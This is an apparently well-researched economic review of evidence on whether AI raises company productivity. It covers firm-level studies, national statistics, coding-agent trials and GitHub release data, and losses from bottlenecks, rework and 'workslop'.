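Company accounts record a business's sales and number of employees, so researchers who use them don't have to rely on executives' impressions of productivity. But well-run companies tend to adopt AI first. In the British data, Yotzov and colleagues found that companies with higher value added per employee were more likely to use it. Anyone who simply compared users with non-users would credit AI with an advantage that the users already had.

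In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank tried to remove that advantage. They combined a survey of about 12,000 companies in the European Union and 800 in the United States with the companies' financial statements. They matched each European company with American ones of the same sector and size, with similar innovation, investment, management practices and use of outside finance. They then used the share of those American companies that had adopted AI to predict whether the European company would adopt it.

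Suppose 60 percent of one German manufacturer's American counterparts use AI, but only 20 percent of another's. The researchers in effect compare the productivity of companies like these two, regardless of which ones adopted AI, and calculate how large AI's effect must be to explain the difference. A talented German manager may both run a productive company and adopt AI early, but she doesn't influence whether the American companies adopt it. Economists call an outside predictor of adoption, such as the American rate, an *instrumental variable*.

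By this method, AI adoption raises labour productivity by an average of 4 percent, as a one-off increase, not 4 percent a year. Medium-sized and large companies gained most, and large ones were almost twice as likely as small ones to use AI (45 percent against 24 percent). Adopters paid higher wages and did not cut jobs in the short run. Spending on software, data and staff training helped companies get the full benefit.

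The method works only if the American companies' use of AI is related to a European company's productivity only through AI. That is doubtful, because the researchers chose the American counterparts partly for their similar management and innovation, and good management and innovation make a company more productive whether or not it uses AI. Aldasoro and colleagues adjust for country, sector, year and financial position. If those adjustments miss some of the difference in management, the 4 percent still includes part of the advantage that better-managed companies already had, which the method is meant to remove.

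The estimate also covers more than the tools Kutcher was probably talking about. The survey question includes big data analytics as AI, so some of the gain may come from systems that companies had before ChatGPT. A company could hardly gain 4 percent from the time chatbots save unless almost all its staff used them. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to *capital deepening*, meaning that adopters gave each employee more equipment, software and other capital to work with, so some of the 4 percent is a return on that investment.

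Other studies of companies differ on the size of the gain. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026), which focuses on companies' inventors, estimates that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.87 percent among adopters and lowered it by 0.7 percent among non-adopters. Total factor productivity is the part of output that neither hours worked nor capital explains. Across all companies, the gain is 0.61 percent. The loss among non-adopters suggests that some adopters may be winning customers from their rivals, in which case adding up the adopters' gains would overstate AI's effect on business as a whole.

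In contrast to the European study, Acharya and colleagues find that adopters spent more on research and development but not on equipment and buildings. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15 percent of the gains in their survey to capital deepening. The studies cover different companies and kinds of AI, so their findings may all be right, but there is little agreement among them on how AI makes a company more productive.

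*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, between 2016 and 2025, large American companies that had gone further with AI did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. The comparison did not correct for which companies adopt AI, and the paper suggests that the resulting bias may run in the opposite direction from the British one. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. If so, the comparison could hide a real gain, because the adopters started out less productive.

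The results may also depend on what companies use AI for. *From the firm- to the application-level* lists a French study covering 2018 to 2020 in which companies that adopted AI had higher sales and more employees. The effects were positive for companies that used AI in computer security but slightly negative for those that used it in administration. A company can have higher sales and more employees without being more productive, and the study ended before chatbots changed what AI could do in administration. Still, the finding is some evidence against the expectation that gains will appear first in office work.

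### Individual companies

Published trials at companies outside software, such as Alibaba and Procter & Gamble, mostly measure one function rather than the whole company's output per hour. An online retailer can get closer to a company-level measure by giving some customers a version of the shop that uses AI and comparing their purchases with those of other customers. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) uses similar field experiments to examine how generative AI affects a retailer's revenue in seven workflows spanning the customer's visit. If staff, prices and other costs stay the same, extra revenue is a gain in the retailer's productivity, though some of it may come from competing shops.

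Employers more often publish how many people use AI than what they produce with it. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the US central bank's regional banks, uses the bank as an example. Eighty-six percent of its staff have had training in AI, and 77 percent use an approved AI tool. The president has seen AI speed up coding and other tasks, but these percentages measure training and use, not output.

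Companies in the St. Louis Fed's region gave a more encouraging account in July 2026. Those that used AI reported that it saved them meaningful time, especially on administrative and routine tasks, according to the bank's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026). AI was also helping them produce more with existing staff, which would raise their labour productivity. But most were still experimenting with AI or making limited use of it.

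Larger companies tell investors mostly about gains they hope for. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Of the sentences about productivity that mentioned AI, about 95 percent referred to the future. Executives have good reason to tell investors about gains they have already made, so few probably have figures they are confident enough to present.

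### National statistics

If most companies had become much more productive, the whole economy would be too. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher number from the same agency because it covers only the third quarter, expressed as an annual rate. One strong or weak quarter can change that rate a lot, so the full-year change is a better guide.

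Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that productivity grew by an average of 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, and 2.16 percent a year from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to the middle of 2025. By then productivity was 1.9 percentage points higher than it would have been at the earlier pace. AI could plausibly have contributed about that much. Workers' time savings imply a gain of 1.2 to 1.6 percent, and Fortune (2026) reports that the bank had earlier estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024.

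However, the 1.9 points depend heavily on the years chosen for comparison, and the late 2010s were a weak period. Quartz (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947, and at the same rate since the end of 2019. Growth since ChatGPT has been almost exactly at that long-run average, and the latest yearly figure is also 2.1 percent.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of customer support agents, is the best-known economist to argue that the gains have become visible. Baslandze and colleagues recount that in 2017 he and his colleagues concluded that AI was not yet appearing in the productivity statistics. By early 2026 he believed it was. American output was still growing strongly although employers had added very few jobs, so each hour of work had to be producing more. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*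 (2026) described a similar pattern for November, when productivity may still have been strong and hiring was lacking.

Differences between industries add to his case. Weak years before the pandemic can't explain why some industries have since sped up more than others. The St. Louis Fed compared each industry's productivity growth from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 with its own earlier trend. Where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity had grown by an extra 2.9 percentage points relative to trend over the period. This is probably the best evidence in the national data that AI has already had an effect, because it links faster growth to the industries where more workers use AI.

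But the connection is too strong for AI to be the only cause. If an industry's productivity rises by 2.9 percent when 10 more workers in every hundred use AI, each of those workers would have to produce 29 percent more for AI to explain the whole rise. Studies of individual workers find gains of 3 to 4 percent over a whole week. If the same relationship held across the entire economy, where about 41 percent of workers use AI, it would mean almost 12 percentage points of extra growth, but the St. Louis Fed found 1.9 points. Industries in which many people use AI must have sped up partly for other reasons, such as strong demand or earlier investment in computing. The bank itself calls the evidence suggestive.

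In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) also found faster growth in industries that use more AI. But a small set of industries accounts for most of the national increase, and differences in AI adoption do little to explain which industries those were. They read this as a sign that AI adoption is still spreading.

Another problem with Brynjolfsson's argument about output and jobs is that average productivity can rise even when nobody becomes more productive. Suppose five people each produce $50 an hour and another five each produce $150, for an average of $100. If one of the less productive workers leaves, the average rises to almost $106, though the others work exactly as before. The Economist argues in The Nightly that something like this has happened in the United States. Tighter immigration policy has removed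 many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and a sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect.

Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's study of earnings calls. Output per hour grew by 2.8 percent over the same year, so almost all of that growth must have come from other sources, such as more capital per worker. AI may still have contributed. If Aldasoro and colleagues are right that companies gain from AI by investing more, part of its benefit would count as capital and not appear in total factor productivity. A single year's figure is also too uncertain to rule out a gain of a few tenths of a percent.

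National statistics are thus consistent with Brynjolfsson's claim of a modest effect, but they can't confirm it, because no one can observe how the same economy would have grown without AI. They also combine software companies with all others, so even a clear rise would not show that companies outside software had gained.

### Absent, small or too small to see

Companies outside software have probably gained, but not much. Small positive effects appear in every British industry, in the finance chiefs' estimates for manufacturing and finance, and in the European accounts. The hours saved by employees could have produced no gain for their companies, but that would need evidence of its own. For a company that uses AI across a good part of its office staff, a gain of around 1 percent fits most of the evidence. The European estimate of 4 percent is higher, but it includes the effect of older technology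 and may include some of the advantage of better-run companies.

A gain of 1 percent would be invisible in almost any single company's accounts. Suppose that productivity growth varies by about 10 percentage points from one company to another because of new customers, lost contracts and price changes. Even if researchers could assign AI at random, they would need roughly 800 companies with it and 800 without it to distinguish a 1 percent gain from chance, and a chief executive has only one company. Kutcher's remark is therefore accurate if "yet to be seen" means that companies can't point to a gain in their results, but probably wrong if it means that there is no gain.

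## Is software development really an exception?

Software development is an exception only if its gains are large enough for companies to see, unlike the roughly 1 percent gains in other fields. Kutcher doesn't say whether he means companies that sell software or the software teams that most large companies employ, including banks and retailers. Most of the evidence is about individual programmers and teams.

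### From autocomplete to coding agents

The first widely used AI coding tools worked like autocomplete, suggesting the next lines of code as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of such a tool at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more tasks. Results differed between companies, and the combined estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it, as novices did in customer support.

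METR's 2025 trial had the opposite result, although its developers used newer tools. According to the programmer and blogger Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Domenic, who took part, puts the number of tasks at 246. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. Contrary to what the developers believed, AI probably slowed them down, though perhaps only slightly.

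METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also been in the first trial, and AI now cut their task times by an estimated 18 percent. The estimate for the 47 new developers was 4 percent. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers kept the work that AI helps with most out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

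Coding agents have since become much more capable. A developer can now give an agent a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent plans the work, edits the code, runs tests and submits the result for review. By August 2026, the best models could solve more than 80 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, according to Implement Consulting Group's *The agentic coding flywheel* (2026).

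The research group Epoch AI looked at contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days someone worked on it, one person contributed changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate these times, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a similar method on 5,305 records of work that seven METR employees did with the agent Claude Code in January 2026. The estimates of their speed with AI ranged from 1.5 to 13 times their speed without it. METR treats these estimates as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

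The real gain may be smaller, partly because people give agents work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

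Even the answers about value may be too high. The median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running its first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked into seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the public output of two and concluded that both had overstated the value.

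Programmers who use current agents probably gain much more than the 3 to 4 percent of working time that the average office worker saves, but there is no reliable figure for how much more. The trials tested older tools, and the newer estimates depend on the judgement of AI models or of the programmers themselves.

### From code to release

Faster coding benefits a company only if more or better software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether it does, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It combines public records of the developers' work from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tool, GitHub Copilot. It identifies users of Claude Code and Codex from the traces those tools leave in public projects.

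Researchers can't simply compare adopters with non-adopters, because people often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's output changed. If an adopter's output doubled while the matched developer's rose by 10 percent, the estimated effect would be 90 percent.

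They measured output at six stages. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a *commit*. They then open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes before they are merged into the project. A *release* is a version of the software packaged for users. The table shows the percentage increase in output at each stage, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own.

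| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All tools, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output, partly because AI tends to write longer code than people do. But the gains also shrink sharply between commits and releases, which longer code can't explain. The 30 percent total for releases adds the effect of autocomplete on developers in 2022 to that of supervised agents on developers in 2025, so it does not describe one group that used both. It also leaves out autonomous agents, because they can't publish a release themselves and their contribution to one is hard to isolate.

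Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G*, while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The output of that next stage is then multiplied by

[*θG*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage's output depends on what the previous stage delivers. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily more material from the previous stage can replace human effort. When *σ* is below 1, extra code is of limited use unless people also review and test more.

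The autocomplete results fit best with *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 54 percent more files, and repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 9 percent more releases. The measured increases were 51 and 10 percent. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent.

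The close fit supports the model only moderately, because the researchers chose the two values to match these results. The model also assumes that developers who save time on coding do not use it for review, so the real limit is probably higher. Supervised agents have already raised releases by 20 percent, perhaps because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that some remaining bottlenecks are technical tasks that people must complete because AI does them badly.

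The effect on releases, which averaged 20 percent, also differed greatly between tools. It was 29 percent for developers who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or Codex. However, the estimates for individual tools are imprecise, and Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrank between commits and releases even when they analysed developers with different levels of activity separately. The separate analysis matters because the overall figures for commits and releases describe different groups of developers, which could explain part of the drop. The researchers could measure the effect on releases only for developers who had published one shortly before adopting a tool, or 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters. These developers may be more active than the rest, and supervised agents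 raised commits by 62 percent among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217 percent among the least active.

To check whether adopters would have become more active anyway, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but there was a lasting rise of 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. The 109 percent rise after developers adopted supervised agents is much too large to be only the result of adopters becoming more active anyway.

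None of this measures labour productivity directly, because the data do not include hours worked. A developer who enjoys working with an agent may spend more evenings on a project, which would raise output without raising output per hour. Releases also vary in size, from one small correction to a year of new features. If AI leads developers to put more into each release, counting releases understates the gain.

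Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. Before the coding agents of 2025, Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month. In April 2026, it gained about 100,000. The number of new Chrome browser extensions roughly doubled from its 2023 level, and the number of new apps in Google's app store recovered modestly from a long decline. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new apps or extensions in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

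Many of the new apps may be poor, or good ones may be harder to find among so many. A company that publishes twice as many apps for the same number of users has produced more software but has little more to sell. However, the figures end in early 2026, and some of the newest apps may find users later.

### Software teams inside companies

The GitHub study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. Most of the evidence on that software comes from consultancies and firms that sell tools to software teams. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes data that the analytics firm Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 percent. Standard measures of how quickly and reliably teams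 deliver software did not change. These teams chose to use AI heavily, so the figures can't establish what it caused, but they resemble the pattern on GitHub. Bain's *The rise of the AI development life cycle* similarly finds that software development has become less than 10 percent more efficient at most companies.

Relyea and colleagues describe McKinsey's most detailed figures, which come from a survey of 334 product and engineering leaders in the second quarter of 2026. Among respondents at director level or above, 25 percent said more than a quarter of their organisation's teams had at least doubled their productivity. But 30 percent said team productivity had fallen.

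Gains that large would be easy to see. If 26 percent of an organisation's teams doubled their output and the others stayed the same, its software department would produce 26 percent more. So if the directors are right, software development is an exception in about a quarter of these organisations. But they were judging their own teams and may have been too generous.

The gains of individual engineers are just as uneven. In the same research, about 80 percent of engineers reported an average gain of only about 3 percent, no more than the average office worker's. The other 20 percent reported an average of 55 percent. The overall average is therefore about 13 percent, with most of the gain coming from the smaller group. McKinsey's *Unlocking the value of AI in software development* gives a similar average from an earlier survey, in which AI saved software teams six hours a week on tasks such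 as testing and improving old code.

Relyea and colleagues also compared organisations by how they had introduced AI. More than a quarter of teams doubled their productivity in only 40 percent of the organisations that had built AI into their work and changed people's roles. The same was true of 27 percent of those that had built it into their work without changing roles, and 17 percent of those that had only adopted some tools.

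McKinsey's publications give very different impressions of how far companies have come. In the April newsletter *Emerging ideas for leaders*, Panas and Coggins (2026) wrote that leading companies were "well on their way to 20-fold productivity". But according to *Capturing AI's full value*, gains of ten to 20 times still seem far away for most companies. In *AI-powered software development*, McKinsey practitioners say that most companies struggle when they extend AI to hundreds or thousands of developers, because planning and security reviews cannot keep up with the coding.

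### Building instead of buying

Coding agents can also raise productivity by letting a company write software it would otherwise have bought. In McKinsey's yearly survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 percent of respondents at organisations that use AI said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. The share was 41 percent in technology and 39 percent among healthcare providers and insurers, but 19 percent in the rest of the insurance industry. The healthcare and insurance groups each had only 40 to 50 respondents, so their figures are rough.

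A company gains from this only if the software takes little time to build and maintain. Suppose the invented claims firm from earlier, which produces $80 of value added per hour, cancels a subscription that costs $20,000 a year. Its value added rises by $20,000, and if hours worked stay the same, its productivity rises by just over 1 percent. But if the replacement takes 250 extra staff hours a year, the productivity gain disappears, even before the firm pays for the coding agent.

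The survey did not ask how much money organisations saved or how long the replacements took to build. An organisation that skipped one minor feature counts the same as one that replaced its whole accounting system. The 32 percent figure is good evidence that coding agents have changed what companies buy, including many companies outside the software industry, but weak evidence that those companies have become more productive. Some of the savings are also lost sales for software companies.

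### Why software might be ahead

Software suits AI in some ways because code follows strict rules and models can learn from the huge amounts of it that developers have published. Pralong adds that software teams had good ways to check new work long before they had AI. They write automated tests, which run a program and compare the result with the correct one. With *continuous integration*, they merge small changes into the shared code often and test each one automatically. They also review one another's code. A team that works this way can accept code from an AI tool without having to trust the tool, because the team will catch many of the mistakes.

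Pralong thinks contact centres were ready for similar reasons. They had spent decades organising customers' requests into queues, tracking whether agents solved them and keeping records of past conversations. He cites the customer support study and the three company trials with programmers as successes. If he is right, software is not the only exception, and other work with clear outcomes and reliable checks should benefit too. But good organisation is not enough, since Alibaba's assistant barely shortened its support agents' chats.

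Pralong's explanation also fits the finding that gains shrink before release. Automated tests can check twice as much code with little extra human effort, but a colleague who reviews it has twice as much to read. Code review makes AI's work safer to use but limits how much of it a team can release. Software's lead over other fields may therefore grow as AI does more of the review, provided it catches mistakes as reliably as people do.

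### Teams, departments and whole companies

Software development is most clearly an exception for a minority of teams. Some appear to have doubled their output, and in perhaps a quarter of organisations, enough teams have done so to make a visible difference to the software department. These figures come from leaders' own reports, but the rise in releases on GitHub makes large gains by some teams plausible. Most teams seem to have gained little, and some may have become slower.

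The evidence is much weaker for whole companies, even in the software industry. A software company also employs salespeople, support staff and accountants, and it needs customers for whatever its programmers produce. The British executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported only slightly larger gains in information and communications than in professional and scientific services, though they answered before companies had much time to benefit from the latest agents. Kutcher is right that software is ahead, but his exception fits particular teams and departments better than whole software companies.

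## Why might workers' gains fail to reach the company?

A company gains less than its AI users do partly because AI affects only some of its working hours. Suppose all of a company's employees work the same hours, and half of them use AI on tasks that fill 30 percent of their time. If AI cuts the time those tasks take by 25 percent, the company saves only 3.75 percent of its total hours.

The company doesn't get full use of the hours saved either. If 40 percent of that time goes into *rework* (checking, correcting or redoing what AI produced) and staff put half of the rest into useful work, only 1.1 percent of the company's hours produce anything extra.

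| | Hours a week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 40,000 | 100% |
| AI users | 20,000 | 50% |
| Users' tasks that AI helps with | 6,000 | 15% |
| Time saved on those tasks | 1,500 | 3.75% |
| Left after rework | 900 | 2.25% |
| Put into useful work | 450 | 1.1% |

Most of the fall from 25 to 1.1 percent happens before any rework. The 25 percent applied to only a small part of the company's work, so this dilution doesn't mean that anyone wasted time. An executive who expects the whole company to become a quarter more productive will be disappointed even if staff use every saved hour well.

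The example also assumes a large time saving. Its users save 7.5 percent of all their hours, about twice the 3 to 4 percent that the average office worker who uses AI saves. With half the saving, the company would end up with about 0.6 percent. The shares for rework and useful work are rough assumptions, with weaker evidence behind them than the figures for time saved.

The business professor Thomas Davenport adds in *Ten Reasons Why We Won't See Productivity Improvements from GenAI* that some of the savings may never exist. Someone who uses AI carefully tries several prompts, checks the result for errors and rewrites it. When Davenport makes his students work this way, they often tell him it takes as long as writing the essay themselves. His other reasons include savings that disappear later and savings that nobody measures.

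### Bottlenecks

Most work passes through several people before a customer gets anything, and AI may speed up only one of the steps. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the speed of the whole process is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a step takes 20 percent of a process's time, doubling the step's speed makes the whole process 11 percent faster, because 1 / (0.8 + 0.1) is about 1.11. Even if AI did the step instantly, the process would be only 25 percent faster.

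Pralong gives the example of a bank that uses AI to read the documents for small-business loans. AI might save two days, but the application still has to pass from sales to credit, compliance and operations. If a loan takes 20 days, including four for document review, saving two days means the customer still waits 18.

The formula covers how long one application takes, but the number of loans the bank can complete depends on its slowest step, the *bottleneck*. Suppose the reviewers can read 60 applications a week and the compliance team can clear 50. If AI lets the reviewers read 120, the bank still completes 50 a week, and the rest pile up waiting for compliance.

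Whether the bank loses the gain depends on what it does with the reviewers' spare time. It could train some reviewers for compliance work and complete more loans, or leave posts empty and complete the same number with fewer people. Either would raise its labour productivity. If the reviewers stay where they are and wait for work, the bank gets nothing from their extra speed.

Pralong's example of a bank is hypothetical. Researchers have measured bottlenecks mostly in software, where gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. One case from another field is Alibaba's support agents, who may have to wait for approval.

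AI can also create a bottleneck by giving reviewers more to check. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the mathematics of queues to show that customers may wait longer even when AI reduces the average time a task takes. If tasks arrive at random and one person handles them, the average wait before work on a task begins is

*W* = *λq* / (2(1 − *λm*)).

Here *λ* is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, *m* is the average hours a task takes, and *q* is the average of the squared hours. Because the hours are squared, a few very long tasks increase the wait much more than they increase *m*.

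Suppose an office receives six files every ten hours, and an employee needs exactly one hour for each. With AI, the employee only checks a draft, which takes half an hour, but one file in 20 contains a mistake that the employee misses and later spends eight hours repairing. The average time spent on a file falls from 60 minutes to 54, but the average time a file waits rises from 45 minutes to two and a half hours.

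The wait inconveniences customers, but it doesn't lower output per hour. The employee in this example spends 10 percent less time on each file and could use that time for other work, so the company's productivity may rise while its service gets worse. The company would lose output only if the delays drove customers away or held up other staff.

Rework can also cancel all the time AI saves. If one file in ten needed the eight-hour repair, the average file would take 78 minutes with AI, longer than without it, even though AI writes the draft almost instantly. In the model, a busy reviewer also has good reason to check fewer drafts, because each check delays other files, and more mistakes get through as a result.

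In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can also shorten the queue a lot when a team is close to overload, even if it saves only a little time on average. If files arrived so quickly that the employee was busy 98 percent of the time without AI, using it would cut the wait from more than 24 hours to 16, even with the occasional long repair. The model is theoretical, so it shows how AI could slow a company down but not how often it does.

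### Rework and "workslop"

When people estimate how much time AI saves them, they may subtract the time they spend correcting its output, but they are much less likely to subtract the time their colleagues spend on what they send. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) uses the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks polished but took little effort and leaves the recipient to do the thinking. For example, a report might read well but reach no conclusion, so the manager who asked for it has to work one out.

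In a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 41 percent recalled receiving a specific piece of workslop that affected their work. Fifty-three percent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The main reason they gave was that they had too much to do. Vague instructions from leaders may add to the problem, since 41 percent said leadership had encouraged them to use AI without telling them in detail how.

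Niederhoffer and colleagues blame workslop on management. Two of them work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers and so benefits from that explanation. Their finding that many people admit to sending poor work is more convincing, because respondents had little reason to make that up.

The best-known estimate of the cost of workslop comes from the same research. Fortune (2025) reports it as $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. The two figures agree if only the 41 percent of employees who received workslop bear the cost, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to $22 million a year. The average over all employees is then about $76 a month. At $60 an hour, the wage in the invented claims firm, that is about an hour and a quarter a month, or a little under 1 percent of working time. This would cancel roughly half of the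 1.2 to 1.6 percent of hours that AI saves a company if 41 percent of its staff use it.

The software company Workday estimates that a similar share is lost. Its *Beyond Productivity* draws on a survey of 3,200 people who use AI or come across it in their daily work, at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Respondents estimated how many hours a week AI saved them and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output from other people. The total time lost was 37 percent of the time saved, which Workday (2026) rounds to "nearly 40%" in its press release.

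Comparing the totals is a sensible way to estimate a company's net saving, because it sets the senders' gains against the recipients' losses. But both totals rest on respondents' own estimates, and Workday calculated them from the midpoints of broad ranges. AI didn't cause all of the lost time, because colleagues also sent each other bad reports before they had chatbots. Workday sells AI products and, in its press release, blames the rework on "one-size-fits-all AI tools".

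Rework took up a smaller share of the time saved at JetBrains, a company that makes tools for programmers. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 412 of its employees. Of the 299 who answered the relevant question, 55 percent had handled material from colleagues that they suspected came from AI, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Technical staff who saved time with a coding agent reported a median saving of 10 hours a week. Rework on colleagues' material therefore took about a sixth of the time the agents saved, although the true share is higher if respondents overestimated their savings. Team leads were more likely than others to handle such material, so the rework may fall on people whose time is expensive.

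Recipients' accounts help explain how a company loses this time. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19 percent, described AI as moving work to the recipient rather than removing it. Some had to verify claims the sender had not checked. Others asked a colleague a question and received a chatbot's answer, which they could have got themselves. One asked colleagues to "assume I've already asked the AI".

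The extra work can also fall on other organisations or on people who don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 10 percent of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Across the 11 occupations in their survey, 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks consisted of reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Davenport and a co-author call it "process slop" when organisations send each other AI-generated material until people lose trust in the whole process.

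The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* describes a slower kind of damage, in which poor AI output degrades the knowledge a company relies on. If so, counting hours of rework understates the damage, because some mistakes stay in the files and mislead people later.

The company loses the time workers spend on rework, except where the extra checking makes the final result better than it would have been without AI. It plausibly loses between a sixth and two-fifths of the saved time this way, but that range comes entirely from workers' own estimates.

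### What people do with the time they save

Even without rework, a saved hour helps the company only if someone uses it. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a McKinsey rival, surveyed 11,749 leaders, managers and office staff for *AI at Work* (2026). Among office staff without managerial duties who use AI regularly, 42 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week. Two-thirds said their employer gave them little or no guidance on how to use the time, and 58 percent said they did not put it into more strategic work. BCG (2026) concludes that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless companies track and deliberately reinvest it.

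The savings in this survey are hard to believe. Even if the other 58 percent saved nothing, the average regular user would save more than 8 percent of a 40-hour week. Since 74 percent of these office staff use AI regularly, their employers would be saving at least 6 percent of staff hours, far more than other surveys suggest. Many respondents probably overestimated their savings, in which case some of the time that BCG thinks is being lost was never saved.

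"Strategic work" is also a narrow test of whether time is useful. An accountant who spends a saved hour on more invoices adds to the company's output without doing anything strategic, so the 58 percent doesn't measure how much time companies waste. BCG also sells advice on strategy, which gives it an interest in separating strategic work from other work.

Workers in Denmark seem to put most of the time they save with chatbots back into work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85 percent of chatbot users spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, and about 30 percent spent more time on the task they had sped up. Fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. The last figure could be too low, because people may not like to admit this, even in a survey by the national statistics office.

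*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a paper by two Bank of Korea economists, concludes that workers take the gains from AI mainly as leisure during working hours. Its survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea asked AI users how the technology had changed the time they spent on each task and the amount they produced. The correlation between the two changes was 0.008, or practically zero. The economists suggest that salaried employees with a fixed amount to do have little reason to produce more. For example, a clerk who has to process 40 files a day earns nothing extra by finishing early and asking for more.

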